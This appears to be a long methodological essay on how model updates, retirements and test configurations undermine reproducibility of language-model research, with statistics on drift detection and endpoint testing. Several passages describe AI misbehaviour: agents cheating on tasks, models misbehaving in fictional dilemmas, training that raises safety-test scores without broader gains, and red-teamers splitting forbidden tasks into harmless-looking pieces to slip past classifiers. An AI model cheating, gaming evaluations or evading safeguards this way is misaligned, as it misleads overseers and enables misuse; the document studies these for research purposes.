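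Pinning also doesn't stop the provider from changing its servers. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent OpenAI the same prompt with the same settings from one account for two months in spring 2026. They collected 69,600 values of "system_fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the server configuration. The code changed for all six model names they tested. The most stable, a dated GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223.

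A new code doesn't show that the answers changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and a new value might reflect only different hardware. Stopping a study at every new code would be impractical. The codes were more useful for identifying which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two dated GPT-4o builds. But OpenAI now lists the code field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

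Researchers should therefore keep their own log that records, for every request, the time, the participant, the model name sent, any name or code returned, the length of the answer, and whether the model refused or the request failed. Answer length is easy to record and can reveal a change in the model, as GPT-4's four-character answers show. If the log lists only the model name for the whole study, nobody can later separate the participants who used one build from those who used another.

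Running all the arms at the same time protects the comparison between them even if the team misses an update. Randomising within each week, or within each day if server faults may last only a few hours, keeps the mix of builds roughly equal across arms. This works only if the arms use the same kind of account and access route, because the provider may update paid and free accounts, for example, on different dates.

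### Repeating a fixed set of test prompts

A team can also check for changes directly by sending the model the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the scores. Suppose it sends 200 algebra questions every week, the same way its participants access the model, and the model gets 80% right at the start and 70% in week 5. If the two sets of answers are independent, the pooled score is 75% and the standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25 × 2 / 200), or about 0.043. The drop of 0.10 is about 2.3 standard errors. An unchanged model would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

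Weekly checks raise the risk of a false alarm. With 12 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can divide the 5% by 12, which raises the threshold for each check to a z of about 2.9. At that threshold, the fall from 80% to 70% is no longer statistically significant, and the team would need just over 500 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 10 points.

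Because the prompts are the same each week, the team can make the test more sensitive by pairing the answers to each prompt and counting how many changed in each direction. If 26 of the 200 went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right, z = (26 − 6) / √(26 + 6), or about 3.5, which passes the stricter threshold. If 50 went from right to wrong and 30 went from wrong to right, the score falls by the same 10 points, but z is only about 2.2. Pairing therefore helps more when the model answers each question more consistently.

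*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more careful version of this method. Before looking for drift, Kaplan compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent drift noise alone can produce. When a later check finds no drift, Kaplan states how large a change it could have missed. Most of the noise came from the models' variability rather than the AI judge that scored the answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

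Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on varying amounts of subtly harmful medical advice to see what the method would detect. The drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved normally until 90% of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. A team whose participants use a reasoning model could therefore run its test prompts both ways. Responses with reasoning on are closer to what participants experience, while responses with reasoning off may give earlier warning of a change.

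If an AI model scores the answers, the team has to keep that model fixed too. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that runs statistical tests. Replacing its Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its false positive rate on one benchmark from 8% to 78%. A change like that in a scoring model could look like a change in the treatment.

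Test prompts can reveal only the changes they cover. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new build liked it. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, so a set of single questions would never have triggered it. A good set of prompts imitates what participants do, including long conversations and requests the model might refuse.

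Researchers should specify in the protocol, in advance, what they will do if a check fails. For a study of one fixed snapshot, a reasonable rule is to rerun the prompts the same day and, if the second run confirms the change, stop enrolling participants and base the main analysis on data from before the change. In the 12-week example, this would leave eight weeks of data and an estimate of 6 points, with a standard error about 22% larger than planned. A team that decides after seeing the results may be tempted to keep the later weeks because they look better. For a study of a changing service, the rule can be to carry on and record the date.

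### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Test prompts measure whether performance changed. Other methods compare the distribution of a model's answers at two times, or at two endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests), to test whether the model itself changed. These methods work even with prompts that have no right or wrong answer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In one version, researchers take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they contain the same token. They average this count over pairs of answers from endpoint A, over pairs from endpoint B, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The statistic is

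(average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B).

If two answers from the same endpoint match at 20 positions on average, and two answers from different endpoints match at 14, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. For identical models it would be close to zero. To test whether 12 could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recompute the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles reach 12, they conclude that the endpoints differ.

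Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), used this test to look for quantised models, whose weights a host has compressed to save money. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, which is no better than chance for a test at the 5% level. They also found large distances between copies of the same model when one came from a reputable host, probably because the hosts ran different software. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that anyone replaced the model.

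Later tests address parts of this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the API with a copy of the model that the researchers run themselves. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt, then ranks the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of serving one model. Its test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints tried, and could detect a host that replaced the model in 10% of requests. It needed a few hundred requests, costing cents. Both methods need a local copy, so researchers can't use them on models whose weights are secret.

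When a model's weights are not public, a team can check an endpoint for changes only by comparing its outputs with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to do this, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these produce sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and only one of the two tokens still appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send very short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token.

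Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive commercial endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host, Together AI, confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The other seven changes have no such confirmation. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year on average.

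The method probably won't help much with the flagship models that many studies test. It works best at a temperature near zero, which some providers no longer let users choose, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It also reacts to changes too small to matter to participants. A team could sensibly use it as an alarm and, when it goes off, run the full set of test prompts that day instead of waiting for the end of the week.

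### Retirement dates

A pinned snapshot lasts only until the provider withdraws it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022 for the models they used. They looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out (2.9%) or was due to be retired within two years.

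The true share of papers that nobody can repeat is probably higher. Wolfrath and colleagues excluded papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", since these names don't identify a model, and they couldn't count models that providers had changed without announcing it. However, some papers may give an exact version in the main text but not in the abstract.

Retirement can also interrupt a study in progress. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it appeared after it was retired. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, also about 16 months later. A team that chose a model with that lifespan on its release day, spent four months on a pilot and then ran a trial over a ten-month school year would finish two months before the model was retired. If the team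 chose the model six months after release, the model would be retired before the trial ended.

Researchers should check the model's retirement schedule before they choose a snapshot, and again before they enrol anyone. For work that others must be able to repeat years later, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using a model with public weights and archiving a copy of the weights alongside the paper. A team that needs a commercial model can save every answer and, before the retirement date, run any further prompts it might need to compare the model with a successor later.

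## What changes from one release to the next

When a provider retires a model, its users usually move to a newer one. Gabashvili (2026) points out in *When Technology Outruns Science* that the release of a successor doesn't by itself make a finding about the old model wrong. The finding may still hold for the new model, but somebody has to repeat the test on that model to find out.

### Fifty findings tested again

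Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested each of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models ranged from small to large, and some had public weights.

The findings range from miscounted letters to flattery, so Queen and Zou put them on one scale, the relative effect size. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. For example, in 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. If a newer model made up 22% of its citations, the relative effect size would be 22/55, or 0.4.

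For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the effect across the models' release dates and took its value on 30 September 2026. They count a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remains. The finding on fake citations would count as expired at a rate of 11% or lower.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, making up citations |
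| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing questions that combine two facts, inventing names of software packages, giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | AI judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the expired findings are about failures of ability that newer models no longer show. The weakened findings include what Queen and Zou call structural limits, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that B is A. They also include social biases and the tendency of AI judges to prefer longer answers.

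Some findings about failures of ability and some about habits of behaviour no longer hold for newer models. These include five of the nine findings about reasoning and six of the eleven about sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and deception. Newer models also leak fewer private details when they summarise meetings, and their rate of failing to answer is no longer noticeably higher in Arabic than in English.

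Newer models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers has grown stronger. Training a model to stand by its answers apparently doesn't prevent other forms of sycophancy.

### What the 44% depends on

The 95% interval around 44% would run from about 30% to 58% if the 50 findings were a random sample of everything published about language models, but Queen and Zou chose findings that many people had cited. Developers hear about famous failures and can train against them, so an obscure failure might last longer. The test questions from a famous paper may also have ended up in the training data of later models.

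Papers that report dramatic effects attract citations, but some of those effects are large partly by chance and would look weaker in a rerun even if the models hadn't changed. Queen and Zou included reproduction checks, which help distinguish effects that weakened as models changed from effects that were overestimated originally.

The trend line averages over models, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose ten models come out in the same month, and nine show no effect while the tenth shows it at full strength. The average relative effect is 0.1, so the finding would count as expired even though it still holds for the tenth model. Queen and Zou acknowledge that this can happen. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up citations in their test, but some other recent models still did. For someone who uses one of those models, its individual result is a better guide than the overall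 verdict.

A trend line can also be wrong about when a finding stopped holding. If an effect vanished suddenly because developers had introduced reasoning models, a smooth line would show a gradual decline over many months.

Each verdict applies to one test, and a slightly different test of the same weakness may give a different result. *Who Flips?*, a 2026 conference paper, also tests whether models abandon correct answers. After a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers show it a coherent argument for one of the wrong options, without the social pressure of an insistent user. The rate of switching to the wrong answer ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across seven frontier models. The two studies may have used different models, but anyone who concluded from the expired finding that models no longer back down would be wrong about at least some of them.

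Summaries of Queen and Zou's study tend to exaggerate it. Their headline claim is that most of the findings had either stopped holding or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Turner (2026) recommends the study in a blog post, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, but summarizes it as showing that most findings don't hold up "a few months after publication". By Queen and Zou's own cut-off, 28 of the 50 findings still hold to some degree.

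### When scores rise and when they don't

A finding that AI performs a task badly can be out of date within 18 months. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the share of known errors that AI checkers could find in policy research. In early 2025, checkers built on the first reasoning models found about 30% of them. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one model found 99% in a test set with a single error per paper.

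A higher score from a newer release doesn't always come from greater ability. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tested three leading models from each of three dates, December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025, on true-or-false logic problems. When the prompt contained only the problem, the 2023 models usually just wrote "True" or "False". They did better when the researchers told them how to reason or gave them an example.

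With the same plain prompt, most of the 2024 models wrote about a hundred times as much as the 2023 models, because they worked through the steps without being told to. They significantly outperformed GPT-4, the best 2023 model, only when the prompt contained no worked example. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 came from prompting that the developers had built in, probably through hidden instructions. The one open model from 2024, which had no hidden instructions, still gave very short answers to the plain prompt.

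The later improvement came after developers had begun training models to reason before they answered. Two of the three models from June 2025 scored almost perfectly.

Advice about prompts can become outdated even if it was correct when given. Telling a model to think step by step made a large difference in 2023 but much less a year later, because by then models did so by default. Researchers who compared the two generations of models using only plain prompts would have mistaken this change in default behavior for a change in ability.

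Researchers may also improve their own software between tests. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as graphic design or data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8%. But the newer tests used a stronger scaffold, so the sixfold rise includes the effect of better software. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round of testing as Fable 5, so the twofold gap between them is a better guide to the effect of changing the model.

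Neighbouring releases can be hard to tell apart. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, ran Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on the same 78 questions. Opus 5 scored 3.8 percentage points lower, but the uncertainty was 6.3 points either way, so the test couldn't distinguish the two by score. Output length differed more clearly, with Opus 5 writing about 23% fewer tokens.

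The choice of questions may have hidden a larger gap in accuracy. To detect small changes in Opus 5.5, NinjaHawk used 78 questions that this model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This excluded any question that Opus 5.5 always answered correctly, even if Opus 5 often failed it. Researchers comparing two releases should choose questions without looking at either model's answers, or screen them on both models.

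Some scores have barely changed between releases. According to SciTechDaily, researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, testing GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Both scored about 60% better than chance after an adjustment for guessing. They probably answered about 80% of the questions correctly, since 80% is 60% of the way from 50% to 100%. But GPT-5 mini is one of the smaller models of its generation, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the best model of 2025 could have done.

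### A slowdown that may have become a speedup

Researchers can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon, but repeating a trial with people takes months, and by then both the people and the AI have changed.

The best-known example is a pair of trials by METR. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract.

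METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
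| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. If the intervals are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the results for the original group and for the returning developers in the newer trial differ by about 2.3 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Newer AI isn't necessarily the cause, since the way developers chose their tasks had also changed.

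METR considers the newer estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. The study required developers to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part on those terms. One who did take part compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR believes the developers who refused were those who expected the most from AI.

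Between 30% and 50% of those who took part also told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI would save one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two, which is 24 hours out of 100. If the developer holds back those two, the trial will measure a saving of eight hours out of 80. The estimate falls from 24% to 10%, even though METR randomised every task it received.

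Some developers didn't finish the tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again make AI seem less useful. Others had trouble recording their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks they disliked. METR thinks the rising value of AI was the main reason for the refusals, but it can't separate the two effects because the pay and the tools changed together.

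This kind of bias will probably get worse with each release that developers find more useful. Developers gave up little by working without AI in a control group in early 2025, but by the end of the year they had to give up something they relied on, so the same protocol attracted different people and tasks.

### Separating the model from its users

To see what a comparison over time can and can't show, write Δ(k, u) for the average effect of AI version k on users u. The change between an early trial and a later one is

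Δ(new, later users) − Δ(old, early users).

Adding and subtracting Δ(old, later users) splits this change into two parts:

[Δ(new, later users) − Δ(old, later users)] + [Δ(old, later users) − Δ(old, early users)].

The first bracketed expression is the gain that today's users get from the new version. The second is the part of the change that comes from the users, because they have learned to use AI better or because the researchers recruited different people. METR's second trial had no group that used the early 2025 tools, so nobody can calculate either part from its results.

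Comparing only the returning developers reduces the effect of recruitment differences but doesn't remove it, because the 10 who came back may differ from the six who didn't. It also doesn't control for learning, since the returning developers had months more practice with AI, and they were choosing different tasks. The tools had changed as well as the model, with many developers moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work for long stretches without supervision.

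The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The estimate for them was closer to zero than for the other group, although AI might help more on smaller, less mature projects because they have less existing code for it to misinterpret. The gap between the two estimates is only about one standard error, so the trial gives no clear evidence that the difference in recruits mattered.

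METR later tried a design that isolates the effect of the model version. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed each eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

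Nobody had to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse, and nobody could hold back a favourite task. Both groups also worked at a time when people had had similar opportunities to learn about AI. But the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Minimising a script's running time is also an unusually clear target, so Fable 5 might have a smaller advantage on work where people have to argue about what counts as an improvement.

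Outcomes other than speed also change. Some developers in METR's second trial said they attempted different types of task with AI agents, and some said the quality of the finished work, including the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Because a person might save five hours on a task of little value, a survey that METR (2026) published in May asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. Surveys like this avoid the problem of refusals, but respondents may misjudge their own speed. Developers in the first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

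Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software teams at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, and compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent back more of the code changes.

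These results don't contradict METR's, since a firm can write code faster without finishing products much faster. They mean a better coding model may bring smaller gains than a trial of individual tasks suggests, until the firm also finds a faster way to check the code. A trial that stops timing when the developer submits the work would leave out the time the firm then spends checking it.

### Alignment updates

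An alignment update can change a study's result even if the model has learned no new facts or skills. During fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of good replies or rewards some kinds of replies more than others. If the people who rate replies prefer those that agree with them, the model will learn to agree with them. If the developer adds examples of refused requests, the model will refuse more often.

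Honesty can change in the same way. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 30. The developer trains it to admit when it doesn't know, and the next release still answers 70 correctly but says it doesn't know the other 30. A study that counts correct answers will find no difference between the two releases, while a study that counts false answers will find a drop from 30 to none.

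In an early example, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and found that the June snapshot answered sensitive questions and gave opinions in surveys less often. A researcher who used GPT-4 to imitate survey respondents would have lost data for reasons unrelated to how well the model could predict people's answers.

A recent test of bias shows that a behaviour can persist from one release to the next and still change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers to act as investors and decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all, and tested the successors of models that providers had retired between runs.

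The successors had the same bias as the models they replaced, but its size and form differed significantly. A change in form could mean that a new model funds a disadvantaged group as often as others but offers it less money. With so many requests, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the bias may have changed only slightly.

The bias didn't depend on the startup's industry, so the finding carried over more exactly between industries than between model releases. A bank that had audited an old model would be right to expect bias in its successor. But if the bank had corrected for the old bias, for example by adding a fixed amount to some founders' scores, that correction might now be too large, too small or applied to the wrong decision.

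A change in behaviour between releases can come from a change in ability rather than from alignment training. Suppose an AI agent cheats on fewer tasks than its predecessor. It may cheat less because it can finish more of the tasks honestly, although a more capable agent may also be better at finding ways to cheat. To separate ability from behaviour, researchers could compare the two releases on tasks that both can complete, and separately on tasks that neither can complete. If one release cheats much more on the second set, ability to do the work can't explain the difference.

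A better score after an alignment update may also mean that the model improved on little more than the test. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training on older Claude models and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Someone who saw only the test score would have thought the model had become safer in general.

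Other training carried over much better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

Two releases with identical scores on a safety test can differ in situations the test doesn't cover. This matters most for a published test that developers can copy. If a model misbehaves in 30% of cases on such a test and its successor in 2%, a researcher should try new situations before concluding that the problem has gone. A fall from 20% to 19% in the new situations would suggest that the training had taught the successor little beyond the published cases.

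### Which findings can reverse

Findings about what AI fails to do are the most likely to change as models become more capable, with failures usually becoming less common. Once a model answers almost perfectly, its failure rate can't fall much further. The failure can still return if someone chooses a smaller model or turns reasoning off.

Findings about refusals, agreement and bias depend more on what the developer decides to train for, so a trend across releases is a poor basis for predicting them. Suppose a company's models refuse 30%, then 20%, then 10% of borderline medical questions. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 0% for the next release, but the company might be sued and decide to raise the rate again. Better capability does not imply a particular refusal rate either, because a model that can answer a question can also refuse it.

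Many findings depend on both ability and behaviour. A model may make up fewer citations because it knows more of the literature (a change in ability), because it can search for papers, or because its developer trained it to admit that it has no source (a change in behaviour). A user who turns search off will lose only the benefit of search. Queen and Zou found that made-up citations have become less common in most new models, but a researcher would need to know why to predict how often the next release will make them up.

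A finding that measures the difference between two things can change sign, because a difference can be negative. One of Queen and Zou's expired findings was that language models preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people. The fitted trend passes through zero and ends with a preference for the human abstracts. Marking down AI-written abstracts to correct for the old preference would now make the error worse.

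The effect of AI on working time is also a difference, between the time it saves and the time it adds. Suppose AI saves a developer 30 minutes of writing on a one-hour task but adds 42 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. The task then takes 72 minutes, or 20% longer. If a better model reduces the added work to 18 minutes, the task takes 48 minutes, or 20% less time. A gradual improvement in the model has reversed the advice on whether the developer should use it. METR's estimates of +19% and −18% fit this pattern, although the newer one is too uncertain to confirm that the sign has changed.

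## Safety tests of models that differ from the deployed one

Safety tests before release often use a model that differs from the one the public gets, sometimes by the developer's choice. Testers may get an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), a version trained without refusals, the finished model without its safeguards, or a setup that no customer has.

All four appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but differ in safeguards and access. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

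### Early checkpoints

Training often continues during safety testing. In Anthropic's exercises on biological and chemical weapons, participants generally used a snapshot that the company calls "earlier (but representative)". METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks.

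If an early checkpoint can do something dangerous, the finished model probably can too, unless later training removed the ability. A checkpoint's failure to do it is weaker evidence that the finished model is safe, because later training may have added the ability. Anthropic therefore tests several snapshots and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. An early checkpoint is a poor guide to how often the deployed model refuses requests or flatters users, because developers shape much of that behaviour late in training.

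To judge whether a checkpoint is "representative", readers need scores for both it and the final model on the same tests. They also need to know which checkpoint produced each result, which is easy to get wrong. In the summary of its risk evaluations, Anthropic states that it ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it explains that several of the biology scores come from the earlier snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had a similar problem. Two days after publication, the company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

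### Versions trained without refusals

Refusals lower a model's score on dangerous tasks, but an attacker who gets around them can use the model's full ability. Developers therefore make "helpful-only" versions, without the training that teaches a model to refuse.

Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot for much of its biology testing because refusals had lowered the scores. That snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't affect its conclusions, but it means the scores aren't a strict upper bound on the model's capabilities.

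Removing a model's refusals may also make its answers worse. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures, and Anthropic says these problems may be worse in the helpful-only version. So an attacker who got past the released model's refusals might have a slightly better assistant than the testers had.

The choice of testers also adds uncertainty. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, but a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

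Testing a helpful-only model can't show how often the released model refuses. Anthropic measured that separately on the final snapshot and found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's claude.ai app improved the results. A company that builds on the API without those instructions may therefore get a less cautious product.

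### Models without safeguards

Testers can leave the model unchanged but switch off the classifiers that block requests. Anthropic ran all its cybersecurity capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials.

Anthropic reports no such scores for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers fired consistently on these tests, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This inference is sound for someone who submits the test tasks as written, but an attacker might disguise them.

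Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, to find out what disguised requests could achieve. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that looked harmless. Six sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but confirming this would require a comparison.

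### Special setups

Some test conditions make a task easier than it would be in the real world. The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so 245 successes show that Mythos 5.1 is very good at writing one part of an attack, but not that it could take over a Firefox user's computer.

Testers can also push a model harder than most users would. On ExploitBench, which uses 16 checks to measure progress towards a full attack, Mythos 5.1 passed an average of 11.80 checks without intervention and 12.61 when the software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

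In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 for misbehaviour, another AI model set up difficult situations and could sometimes write part of Mythos 5.1's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. The audit can reveal behaviour that ordinary use would rarely trigger, but because the situations are chosen to be difficult, it can't show how often customers will encounter that behaviour. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

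Other setups make a model look worse. Teams of biologists testing Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reported significant operational problems that came from the product surfaces and tools, not necessarily the model (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Even a routine update to the test software can change which model scores higher. When Anthropic changed its version of a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

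### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November pair also share one underlying model. A single test of ordinary capabilities can largely serve both products. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

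The match isn't always so close, because safeguards sometimes react to harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous pair, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Before using one capability score for both products, researchers should check how many of the test's requests trigger the safeguards.

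A misuse result can't be shared in this way. Suppose the underlying model completes 80% of a set of harmful tasks, and the weaker model that handles flagged requests completes 30%. With safeguards off, Mythos completes 80%. If Fable's classifiers catch 95% of the requests, whatever the task, Fable completes

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% = 32.5%.

If attackers learn to disguise their requests so that the classifiers catch only half, the figure rises to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The model weights are the same in all three cases. Fable's misuse rate depends on the classifiers, the fallback model and the attacker's skill, none of which the Mythos test measured.

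In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 fall back to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests fall back to Opus 5, but API customers have to configure a fallback themselves. Researchers studying misuse of Fable 5.2 should therefore report which route they used.

Readers of Anthropic's product page could easily confuse the two products. The column headed "Fable 5.2" includes scores for cybersecurity (76.3% and 89.6% on two tests) and protein design (85.1%) that belong to Mythos 5.2. The page labels these scores correctly, but someone who copied the column into a spreadsheet would credit Fable 5.2, the public product, with abilities that its safeguards are meant to block.

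The name "Mythos" refers to different configurations in different chapters of the 5.1 system card. In the cybersecurity chapter, it means the model with safeguards off. In the chapter on harmful requests, Mythos and Fable both run without their extra production safeguards. Where that chapter distinguishes them, "Mythos" means the model reached through the API with no system prompt, and "Fable" means the model in claude.ai with a nearly final system prompt.

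### The Llama 4 Maverick leaderboard entry

Safety testers usually modify a model to reveal the worst it could do, but a developer can also modify one to make its product look better. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, and advertised its score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it second on the leaderboard. LMArena users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

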